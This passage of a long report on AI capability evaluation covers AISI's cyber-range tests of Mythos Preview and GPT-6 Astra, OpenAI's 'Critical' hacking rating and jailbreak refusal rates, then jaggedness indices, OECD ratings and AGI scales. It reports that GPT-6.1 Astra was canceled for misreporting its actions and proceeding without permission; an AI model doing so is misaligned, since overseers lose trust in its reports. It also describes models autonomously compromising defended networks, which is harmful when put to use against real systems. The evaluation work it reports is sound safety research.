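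AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it was inside, but AISI could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones. The simulated company had no security staff to notice the attack and lacked common defensive software. The model started with access to the network, and the test did not penalize it for actions that would have set off alarms.

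The test also included only ten attempts, and three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The budget of 100 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes) probably lowered the success rate, since the model was still making progress when it reached the limit. A well-funded attacker could use more tokens and would probably succeed more often, although the test was easier than a real attack because it had no defenders.

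### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviewed the public evidence on two abilities that Anthropic had announced together. Vulnerability discovery means finding a weakness in software. Exploit development means working out how to use a known weakness to make the software do something it should not. An attacker needs both to use a new flaw.

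For exploit development, Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks into a cyber version of its general capabilities index. In April, Mythos Preview had a score that the trend since early 2025 would have reached about seven months later, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

Epoch had to make some judgements to calculate these figures. For example, one benchmark has 898 real vulnerabilities, and its creators estimated that only 60% to 70% of them could lead to a full success, so Epoch treated 65% as the highest possible score. Epoch found that other reasonable limits gave similar results. The exact lead is uncertain, but even the bottom of the interval puts Mythos Preview well above the trend.

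The evidence on discovery was much less clear, because no suitable benchmark was still hard enough to separate the best models. Epoch instead counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 notable organisations recorded each month. The count was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, which is 3.6 times as many. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for running the model, so the organisations were probably searching much harder as well. If they had tripled their effort, for instance, the number of flaws found per unit of effort would have risen by only a factor of

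3.6 / 3 = 1.2.

Epoch could not separate the effect of the model from the effect of the money spent. The partners' own reports have the same weakness. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated Mythos Preview as equal to elite security researchers but said the model had found no new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, reported that the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. Neither Mozilla nor Palo Alto Networks ran an older model on the same code with the same budget.

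Mythos Preview had less impressive results on curl, a widely used program for transferring data. It found one low-severity vulnerability and reported four others that turned out not to be real. Curl's lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it was better at finding problems than earlier tools.

Curl was an unusually hard case because it is one of the most heavily audited programs in the world, and its maintainers had reportedly already run several AI scanners on it. If the scanners had found nearly every flaw, even a far better model would have had little left to find. The result is therefore better evidence of how much a well-audited project can gain from the model than of how capable the model is.

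Epoch thought that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview was probably better mainly in raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws were serious. The model can check a suspected flaw by trying to exploit it. Fewer false alarms can save a lot of work. If each report takes an hour to check, a programmer spends 20 hours per real flaw when one report in 20 is correct, but only five when one in five is correct, as with curl.

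### The sceptics' case

Sceptics thought that Anthropic had exaggerated. They pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of benchmarks and had been launched without causing a catastrophe. AISLE, a security start-up, claimed that some small models that anyone can download could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities. Anthropic also stood to benefit, since calling a model too dangerous to release advertises it.

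AISLE's claim is relevant to discovery, but how strongly it counts depends on how much code the small models had to search, because recognising a flaw in a short passage is far easier than finding it among millions of lines. The argument from GPT-5.5's launch is weaker. OpenAI had been adding protections against hacking to its models since February, a few weeks without a disaster is a short trial, and the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave its partners was much better than GPT-5.5 at exploitation.

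The model's skill at exploiting known flaws was also enough to justify Anthropic's decision to restrict access for a period, although the evidence for its stronger claim, a leap in discovering new flaws, was weak. Many organisations are slow to install fixes, so a model that exploits known flaws very well would help attackers even if it never found a new one. Epoch AI concluded that wide access to such a model would probably force organisations to fix flaws much faster or suffer more successful attacks.

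### One name, two models

Much of the argument came from how people described the model. Epoch found that "Mythos Preview" referred to two versions, an early one from partway through development and a stronger one that partners received on 7 April. The early version was very close to GPT-5.5. According to gentic.news, AISI's comparison found that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on expert challenges and Mythos Preview 68.6%, and that GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 3. Sceptics who called the models equal were right about the early version, but Anthropic's partners had the stronger one.

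Some tests were also too easy to show the difference between the models. By May, Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest narrow tasks on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed the limit. The difference became visible only after researchers published harder exploitation benchmarks.

Token budgets and scoring rules also varied. AISI gave models 40 times as many tokens on its ranges as on the tasks it used to measure trends. On OpenAI's own ranges, a model gets credit if any of 16 attempts succeeds, whereas AISI reports the share of attempts that succeed. As with the any-of-four scores on coding tasks, this choice can greatly change the result. A model that succeeds on 30% of independent attempts would score about 30% under AISI's rule but almost always pass under OpenAI's.

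A description that named the version, the ability and the budget would have left much less to argue about: "The version that partners received in April 2026 is much better than GPT-5.5 at exploiting known flaws. An earlier version took over a small simulated network without defenders in 3 of 10 attempts, using a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt. Nobody has yet shown that either version finds more new flaws than older models for the same money."

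### A limit that lasted a month

AISI also reported in April that Mythos Preview failed to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. AISI warned that this did not show the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because the model had got stuck in the office part of the network.

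*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version, which AISI tested in May, completed "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts and "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10. The rise from three successes to six on "The Last Ones" could easily be luck. The "Cooling Tower" result is more informative, because one success disproves a claim that a model cannot do a task, however many times it has failed.

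Epoch identifies this newer version as the one that partners had been using since 7 April. If so, the statement "Mythos Preview cannot complete Cooling Tower" was already wrong about the version partners were using when AISI published its first report. Readers could not have known this, because both versions had the same name. AISI concluded that a later version of the same model can change estimates of what the best AI can do.

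AISI's forecasts also went out of date. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, though AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more and could not tell whether a new trend had begun. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* found signs that capture-the-flag challenges were becoming too easy, and called for tests with active defenders.

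### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI reached a similar decision in August, this time under a formal policy. Its Preparedness Framework rates a model's hacking ability, and "Critical" is the highest level. A model reaches it by meeting either of two conditions. It can find unknown flaws of every severity and build working exploits for them in many well-protected, important systems without human help. Or it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, from start to finish, when given only a general goal. (To harden a system is to strengthen its defences.)

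OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that the company could not rule out this level for Astra, a model still in development. Before it knew whether Astra had the ability, OpenAI paused internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security rules and began to monitor every use of it as an agent.

Twenty-five days later, OpenAI judged in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to meet the threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark of exploit development, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training. The company therefore built a new test from 20 flaws that had become public between June and August. Astra did much better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. Human experts also watched Astra defeat the protections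 of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though it had put the model at the top of its own scale. The framework allows this if safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI believed that they did. It offered the model first to a limited set of organisations and then to all paying ChatGPT users and to software developers, but kept the most advanced hacking abilities for a small group of testers. Five months earlier, Anthropic had withheld a model that its policy allowed it to release, so a customer or a regulator cannot tell from a threshold rating alone who will be able to use a model.

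The decision to release depended on the safeguards, which are harder to describe than the model's ability. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because Astra failed to refuse about one in twelve of these requests, OpenAI also relied on separate programs that look for misuse. It also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users the company had flagged as high-risk.

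Irregular, an outside evaluator, gave a more limited description of the same model. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that attackers could use the model to do meaningful harm to real systems, but that the model did not succeed against "fully hardened targets". OpenAI's definition of "Critical" also depends on the word "hardened", which has no agreed measure. Irregular's and OpenAI's findings can both be true if Irregular's targets had stronger defences.

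### The December test

AISI had meanwhile built a harder range, Zero Energy, with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK government's authority on computer security. The range represents a company doing sensitive research. In earlier ranges, AISI had planted a weak route for models to find. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026), the new range had stronger security and no planted route. AISI switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so its results measure the models' abilities rather than what a member of the public can get them to do.

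| Model | Runs that solved the range | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The times and costs come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The five hours in the headline is the time of the fastest of the twelve runs, about a third of the median. Some other coverage compared that time with the five months AISI took to build the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares building a test with passing it, and does not show how long human attackers would take.

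Because of a setup error, the models started with more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login details, but they were effectively in the position of an attacker who already has a foothold in the network, so it is too strong to say they "broke into a company network". The error matters less for the comparison with "The Last Ones", since models also started inside that network. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

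Zero Energy had automated security controls but still no security team. The question AISI left open in April, whether a model could attack a well-defended network, is now partly answered. These two models can overcome stronger technical defences, but the test did not show that they could do so while people were trying to stop them. The range was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, which gave the models fewer ways in but also less to search.

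Twelve successes in twelve runs make it very likely that GPT-6.2 Astra would succeed at least 78% of the time on this network under these conditions. They are weaker evidence about other networks, because all twelve runs attacked the same one. Thesis9 reports that AISI called the result "a floor, not a ceiling" and found original security research in the models' work, which it had not seen on its ranges before. AISI also noted that GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed, might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

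AISI thought its results supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating, particularly the condition about new attacks on hardened targets. The setup error and the lack of defenders weaken this support somewhat, but the condition does not mention defenders, and AISI's finding is independent of OpenAI's tests.

### Release decisions after the rating

AISI ran its tests of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, on a version that OpenAI had not yet released, and published the results two weeks after the model came out. OpenAI launched the model with the "Critical" rating and tighter safeguards around high-risk security work. It gave a more permissive version only to approved security users, whom it continued to monitor.

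The one Astra model that OpenAI did cancel, GPT-6.1 Astra, had a different problem. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It ‘Regressed’ on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model was not always honest about what it had done and pushed ahead with tasks without asking for permission. OpenAI had already released a model with "Critical" hacking ability, so it canceled this one because of how the model usually behaved, which a capability rating does not cover.

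Developers can restrict only their own models. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026) compares a model from Moonshot AI with Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June as a slightly stronger successor to Mythos Preview. The two performed about equally on three new ranges, and neither completed AISI's hardest range. Moonshot AI published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, the numbers that make up the model, in November. Anyone can now download the model and remove its safeguards, and the release can't be undone.

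Anthropic's restriction therefore gave defenders a lead of about seven months, from April to November. In July, AISI had estimated that downloadable models trailed the best closed ones at hacking by four to seven months, so this lead was at the upper end of that range. In its first two months, the organisations in Epoch's count recorded far more flaws than they had a year earlier. How much safer this made anyone depends on how many users installed the repairs, which Epoch's count does not measure.

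## Scales and indices for uneven abilities

Claude Mythos Preview had a clear lead at exploiting known software flaws, but its lead at finding new ones was unproven. A single rating for "hacking" would have hidden that difference. Researchers call a system jagged if its strengths and weaknesses differ from the usual human pattern. Several groups have proposed capability profiles, which give a system's level on several abilities instead of one overall score, and some have tried to summarize the unevenness in a single number.

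### The experiment with consultants

The word "jagged" comes from a 2023 experiment at Boston Consulting Group, reported in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026). Each of the 758 consultants who took part received one of two assignments. In the first, 385 consultants invented a shoe for a neglected market and planned its launch in 18 steps. In the second, the other 373 studied a company's brands and told its chief executive which had the most potential to grow. In each group, about a third worked without AI, a third used GPT-4, and a third used GPT-4 with training materials on prompting.

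The researchers had adjusted both assignments in advance so that GPT-4 could do useful work on the shoe assignment from simple instructions but would probably get the brand case wrong. In the brand case, the spreadsheet looked complete, but the interview notes contained details that changed the answer.

| Measure | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe: steps completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
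| Shoe: quality, out of 10 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Brand case: correct answer | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Brand case: coherence, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |
| Brand case: minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |

On the shoe assignment, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more steps, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that graders rated 32% higher. On the brand case, they were 19 percentage points less likely to be right, but their recommendations were more coherent, even when wrong. A manager who judged the reports by how well they were argued would have missed the drop in accuracy. The trained group did worse on this case than the untrained one, although that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

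Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the boundary between tasks where AI helps and tasks where it does harm a "jagged frontier", because tasks that look equally hard to a person can lie on either side. According to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), the consultants failed because they trusted GPT-4's analysis, not because they misunderstood the assignment.

The researchers tested only one task outside the frontier and had designed it to defeat GPT-4, so the experiment cannot show how much of a consultant's work lay outside. The experiment also used a model from April 2023, and a newer one might solve the case easily. The finding about people may last longer, since the participants were highly trained professionals doing familiar work. The published paper does not support the figure in VentureBeat's headline, *Enterprise workers gain 40 percent performance boost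 from GPT-4, Harvard study finds*, which also leaves out the brand case.

### Three ways to draw a profile

A profile needs a list of abilities. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, compares three kinds of list.

| Framework | What it covers | Advantage | Disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive abilities | Reasoning, memory and other categories from psychology | Only 10 to 20 categories | May not predict useful work |
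| Practical skills | Writing, coding, social skills and so on | Easy to match to a job, with many existing benchmarks | No natural list; one European database has about 14,000 skills |
| Deployed impacts | The tasks for which people actually use AI | Relevant to economic policy | Lags behind events and changes with patterns of use |

The accounts office would learn more from "reads handwriting" than from "visual processing", so a list of practical skills would suit it best. A cognitive list is more useful to researchers who want to know what models still lack, but many of the necessary tests do not exist yet. When Google DeepMind published its own cognitive framework in March 2026, it also announced a public competition to build tests for it (Burnell and Kelly (2026), *Measuring progress toward AGI*).

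A profile weighted by actual use may also make a model's abilities look more even than they are, because people stop giving the model tasks it fails at, and those tasks become rare in the data.

None of the three lists can show unevenness within a category. As *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) points out, a model may succeed on one prompt and fail on another that looks almost the same.

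### The jaggedness index

Test results come in different units, so Morris and colleagues convert each one to a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which a model is above or below the human average. (The standard deviation measures how widely people's results vary.) They then clip each score at a limit C, for example 3, so that one extreme result cannot dominate the profile:

z′ = max(−C, min(C, (x − μ)/σ)).

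Here x is the model's result, μ is the human average and σ is the human standard deviation. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the model's clipped scores over N tasks:

J = √[(1/N) Σ(z′ − m)²],

where m is the average of the clipped scores. J is zero if the model is equally far above or below people on every task.

Their worked example uses AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with 15 questions, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. Human contestants averaged 6.24 correct answers on AIME with a standard deviation of 3.5, while Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 13.20. Its z-score in mathematics is therefore

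(13.20 − 6.24)/3.5 = 1.99.

On the puzzles, people averaged 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 41%, for a z-score of −1.02.

| Model | Mathematics | Visual reasoning | Average | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

Both of Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores are 1.50 away from their average, so J is 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro improved at both tasks but much more at the puzzles, which narrowed the gap and reduced J to 0.91.

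### How far the index can be trusted

Morris and colleagues present these figures to illustrate the method, and two tasks are too few to make a profile. With only two scores, J is half the difference between them. If a third test found Gemini 3 Pro two standard deviations below the human average, its J would rise from 0.91 to 1.76, above the older model's figure in the table.

The choice of test for each ability matters as much as the number of tests. Gemini 3 Pro was slightly better than the average person on ARC-AGI-1. But in March 2026, *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* (Harvey, 2026) reported that the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro and other leading models scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3, where people scored 100%. A profile that measured reasoning with ARC-AGI-3 would have shown a severe weakness instead of a mild strength.

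J also depends on the people used for comparison. The example compares Gemini's mathematics scores with those of experts, but its puzzle scores with those of ordinary people. Suppose ordinary adults would average one correct answer on AIME, with a standard deviation of 1.5. Both models would then score more than eight standard deviations above that average, which the formula clips to 3. J would change to 2.01 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.26 for Gemini 3 Pro.

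A model that made no mistakes on either test would still have a J of 0.47, and this "jaggedness" would come entirely from the tests. A perfect score is 2.50 standard deviations above the human average on AIME but only 1.57 on ARC-AGI-1.

Clipping can produce the opposite error. Suppose a model is 4 standard deviations above people at writing and 12 above them at coding. With a limit of 3, it scores 3 on both, so J is 0 instead of 4. As models pass the limit on more tasks, J will fall towards zero whether or not their abilities become more even. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that the limit is somewhat arbitrary and suggest tying it to a human standard, such as the 99th percentile, or using a different method based on medians. A percentile limit would be easier to interpret but would still hide differences above it.

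Finally, J does not show where a model is strong or weak. A model that matches the average person on nine tasks and is three standard deviations better or worse on the tenth has a J of 0.90, whether the tenth task is hacking or writing poetry. Someone deciding whether to release or use the model needs its full profile of scores.

Even a perfect measurement of J would not show whether a high value is good or bad. Morris and colleagues suggest that a very jagged system might be dangerous because it combines a superhuman skill with poor judgement, but also that it might be safer than a smooth one because it would need human help to carry out a complex plan. They expect jagged systems to complement workers more often than replace them, but have not tested this. A developer could still run the same tests with the same human baseline on each new version, and examine the profile when J changes a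 lot.

### The OECD's expert ratings

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, rates AI capabilities using expert judgement instead of a formula. It spent five years developing its AI Capability Indicators, and 32 experts wrote the accompanying technical report. The indicators cover nine areas, each with a scale from 1 (problems that AI solved long ago) to 5 (every aspect of the corresponding human ability). According to the OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities*, a system must "consistently and reliably" show most aspects of a level to be rated at that level.

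| Level in November 2024 | Areas |
|---|---|
| 3 | Language; creativity; knowledge, learning and memory; vision |
| 2 | Social interaction; problem solving; metacognition and critical thinking; manipulation of objects; robotic intelligence |

Language models barely reached level 3 on the language scale. They met most of that level's description, including the use of many languages, but they still made up facts, reasoned unreliably and could not learn while in use.

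All nine ratings are 2 or 3 partly because the experts put steps that AI had already achieved at the lower levels of the scales and the remaining steps at the upper levels, so the best systems were bound to score near the middle. A 3 for vision and a 3 for creativity therefore do not mean that AI is equally close to human ability in both, and an average of the nine numbers would have no clear meaning.

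The ratings also draw on different systems rather than describing one product. The OECD gives AlphaZero, a program that plays board games, as its example of level 3 creativity, and considers language models typical of level 2. Sony's robot dog AIBO and GPT-4o both get a 2 for social interaction, AIBO because it has a body and basic perception, and GPT-4o because of its memory for social information. A buyer who read the table as a profile of ChatGPT would credit it with other systems' abilities.

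The OECD designed the indicators for policy on work and education. *The OECD AI exposure measure* (2026) compares AI's level in each area with the level each occupation requires. It finds the smallest gaps in administrative work and routine information processing, and larger ones in jobs that need contextual judgement, understanding of other people, or responsibility for complex decisions. A government could use these results to decide which training programmes to review first. A small gap does not mean workers will lose their jobs, since that also depends on regulation and on whether employers adopt AI.

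### A percentage of human intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that is about as capable as people across a broad range of tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the standard at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It uses ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists developed by analysing how people's results on many tests correlate. Each ability is worth ten points, so a system that scores 100 would count as AGI.

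| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5's zero for storing memories may matter more than its total of 57, which seems to place it a little more than halfway to human ability. The model could not keep learning from experience after its training. Users can partly get around this by giving a model long documents to work from. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion" because a strength hides a weakness. They warn that a system with a total of 90 and a zero for memory storage would still have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing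 the profile with the total.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to using an arithmetic mean because it lets strengths make up for severe deficits. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would give GPT-5 a total of zero. That seems too harsh for a model with so many uses. The right penalty depends on the job, since some tasks don't need long-term memory.

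In *The Shape of AI*, published in One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers behind the consultant experiment, gives an example of how a small weakness can matter. In one study, GPT-4.1 reproduced and updated 12 reviews of medical research in two days, work that would normally take about 12 years of human labour. But it could not email the original researchers to ask for unpublished data. That limitation caused less than 1% of the errors, but it meant a person still had to finish the work.

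A low score can also point to the wrong weakness. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, report that leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher on a visual intelligence test when they received the puzzles as text. The models could apparently do much of the reasoning but had trouble seeing the images. A developer who took the lower score as a measure of reasoning might try to improve the models' reasoning instead of their perception.

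The score also depends on the configuration. Both models got no points for avoiding hallucinations, and one of the main tests of this asks factual questions without internet access. Hendrycks and colleagues regard web search as another workaround. Excluding it makes sense for studying a model's memory, but not for choosing a product that always searches the web.

### DeepMind's levels of AGI

The best-known scale for general ability is Levels of AGI, which Morris and other researchers at Google DeepMind proposed in 2023. It compares systems with skilled adults:

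| Level | Minimum standard |
|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2: Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3: Expert | 90th percentile |
| 4: Virtuoso | 99th percentile |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human |

The scale rates narrow and general systems separately. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, is a Virtuoso narrow system, but a general system must meet the standard for its level across most tasks. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) notes that on this scale the systems of about 2024 were only "Emerging AGI". The paper considers the choice between "narrow" and "general" too crude, and proposes five levels of generality based on how many kinds of task a system has mastered. These levels would help to describe a model that is excellent in a third of all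 fields and poor in the rest, since such a model is neither narrow nor general in the usual sense.

A general rating reflects a system's weaker abilities, so it can badly understate its best ones. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses "AGI" for systems at the Competent level, and expects the first of them to be superhuman at many tasks already. Hendrycks and colleagues note that AI capable of cyberwarfare or creating a pandemic could arrive before AGI. A government that waited for "Competent AGI" before requiring safeguards could therefore act too late.

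Definitions matter most when money or legal duties depend on them. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI and Microsoft had considered defining AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit, a standard that a narrow but popular product might meet. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) examines the claim that current AI is AGI because it beats well-educated adults at many cognitive tasks. The claim held under a definition based on task performance but failed under definitions based on human psychological tests or on how efficiently a system learns new skills. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, so other people might reach different verdicts. A contract or law that mentions AGI needs to specify the test and who will apply it.

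### Abilities that people do not have

All of these scales measure AI against people. Morris and colleagues warn of an "anthropomorphization trap", in which researchers look only for human-like abilities and overlook others. GPT-5 gets full marks for reading and writing, as a very proficient adult would. That score doesn't reflect whether a model can also screen 146,000 citations in two days, as GPT-4.1 did for the medical reviews. The z-score also fails on tasks that nobody can do, because the human standard deviation is then zero and the formula divides by it.

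*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) goes further and rejects human performance as the natural reference point. It argues that human intelligence is a collection of specialised abilities, and proposes measuring how quickly and efficiently a system learns important new tasks, including ones that people cannot do.

Learning speed would be useful to a company whose work changes often. But an employer deciding whether a person must check a model's work still needs to know how the model compares with the person, which learning speed doesn't measure. For abilities without a human equivalent, an absolute measure would be enough, such as the number of documents a system can screen in an hour and the share of relevant ones it misses. A profile could list these measures next to the human comparisons.

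### Decisions and expiry dates

| Description | Decision it could inform | What makes it out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Profile of practical skills | Which tasks to give a model | A new model, tool or setting |
| Jaggedness index | Whether to investigate a new version | A new model, or different tests |
| OECD indicators | Which jobs and courses to review | A better system in any of the nine areas |
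| AGI score | What to research next | A new model, especially one with better memory |
| Levels of AGI | Whether a system meets a legal or contractual definition | A new model for the rating; the scale itself can last longer |

The published ratings are out of date. In *From PISA to AI*, the OECD acknowledged that its ratings needed to reflect the systems of 2025 and promised to update the scales in early 2026, but its overview still gives the levels for November 2024. If the exposure measure relies on those levels, it probably understates how close current AI is to being able to do office work. In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, although GPT-5 was a year old.

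Single abilities can change even faster. GPT-6 Astra scored nearly perfectly on ARC-AGI-3 only about six months after the leading models had almost completely failed it. Mollick expects more sudden jumps, because developers concentrate on whatever weakness is holding their models back. Khoja estimated a 50% chance that a publicly released model will score above 95% on the AGI definition by the end of 2028, and later said that newer models had made this forecast more certain.

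Even an up-to-date profile describes only the results of the tests it is based on. To estimate whether a system will succeed at a task that nobody has tried, one also needs to know how much of each ability the task demands.

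## Ability profiles that predict success on new tasks

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) offers one way to measure those demands. Its method, ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), uses rubrics to rate how demanding a question is on 18 dimensions. ADeLe rates a model's abilities on the same scales, so a user can compare them with a question's demands and predict whether the model will answer a question that nobody has tried on it. The final version appeared in *Nature* in April 2026.

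### Demand levels

Eleven of the rubrics cover mental abilities, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and working out what other people think. Five cover fields of knowledge. The last two cover volume (how long a competent person needs for the question) and atypicality (how unlikely the question is to have already appeared in textbooks or online). A separate number, unguessability, is the chance that a guess will be wrong, which is 75% for a multiple-choice question with four options.

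A question scores 0 on a dimension it does not involve and 5 if its demand is at or above the highest level. One medical question scored 5 for applied sciences (which include medicine), 4 for natural sciences, 3 for logical reasoning, 2 for quantitative reasoning and 0 for understanding other minds.

The levels have an intended meaning in terms of people. A question is at level l if a group of 10^l people has about a 95% chance of including someone who can answer it. If a share q of people can answer it, then

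1 − (1 − q)^(10^l) = 0.95.

This gives a q of about 26% at level 1, 3% at level 2 and 0.3% at level 3, so q falls roughly tenfold with each level. These shares show how the levels are spaced, but they don't come from tests of people.

GPT-4o applied the 18 rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, which produced 289,944 ratings. Five people rated a sample of the questions and then settled on consensus ratings. Average agreement was 0.83 among the five people and 0.86 between GPT-4o and their consensus, on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good agreement.

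### Success curves and ability scores

Zhou and colleagues then ran 15 models, from small early ones to OpenAI's o1, on all the questions. To measure a model's ability on one dimension, they took the questions at each level and dropped those that demanded more on another dimension. They then plotted the share of correct answers at each level and fitted a falling S-shaped curve. The model's score is the level at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, scored 4.3 for knowledge of natural sciences, based on 3,785 questions.

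Llama answered 62% of those questions correctly. Adding 500 copies of each level 5 question would bring that figure below 40%, although the model had not changed. Its ability score would stay at 4.3, because its success rate at each level would be the same. The ability score also depends only on the model's own results, whereas the model's place on the Epoch Capabilities Index depends partly on the other models and benchmarks in the calculation.

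Scores above 5 are less trustworthy because the questions stop at level 5 and the curve has to extend beyond the data. The researchers guide the curve by assuming that every model would fail completely at level 20, and this assumption carries half the weight in the fit.

As people already suspected, the profiles showed that larger models knew more and that models trained to reason step by step did better at logic and mathematics. More surprisingly, the reasoning models also did better at questions about other people's beliefs, though this result is based on only about 300 questions. In both model families where the researchers could compare sizes, the largest model was little better than the second-largest on almost every dimension.

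### What the benchmarks measure

A good benchmark for one ability has questions that require different levels of that ability and little of any other. Few of the 20 benchmarks meet both conditions. The Civil Service Examination benchmark is meant to measure logical reasoning, but its questions also require a good deal of nearly every other ability. Benchmarks of reasoning about time, such as TimeQA, cover too narrow a range of difficulty to show how a model's performance changes as the questions get harder.

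In a 2026 essay, the ADeLe Team gave validity scores to 14 benchmarks. Each score is the number of abilities that a benchmark's makers said it measured and that it did measure, divided by the number that met either condition. SciBench, a set of science problems, scored highest, with two out of five, or 40%. Nine benchmarks scored zero, including the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam, though it plainly requires some reasoning. Zhou and colleagues also count a narrow range of difficulty against a benchmark, which may explain some of the zeros.

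Demand levels also help explain the disagreement over whether language models can reason. According to Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the research, the same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" test and below 15% on another because the second is far more demanding. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) concludes that both sides were partly right. A researcher who reports that a model "cannot reason" should therefore give the demand level at which it failed.

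### Predicting right and wrong answers

For each of the 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a small program to predict from a question's 19 numbers whether the model would get it right. They compared it with two programs that used the question's text instead. One used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words, and the other was a language model, Llama-3.1-8B, with additional training for the task. The table gives the AUC, which is the chance that the program rates a question the model got right above one it got wrong. The averages give more weight to the more accurate models.

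| Questions to predict | Demand levels | Embeddings | Trained Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Questions from unfamiliar tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Questions from unfamiliar benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

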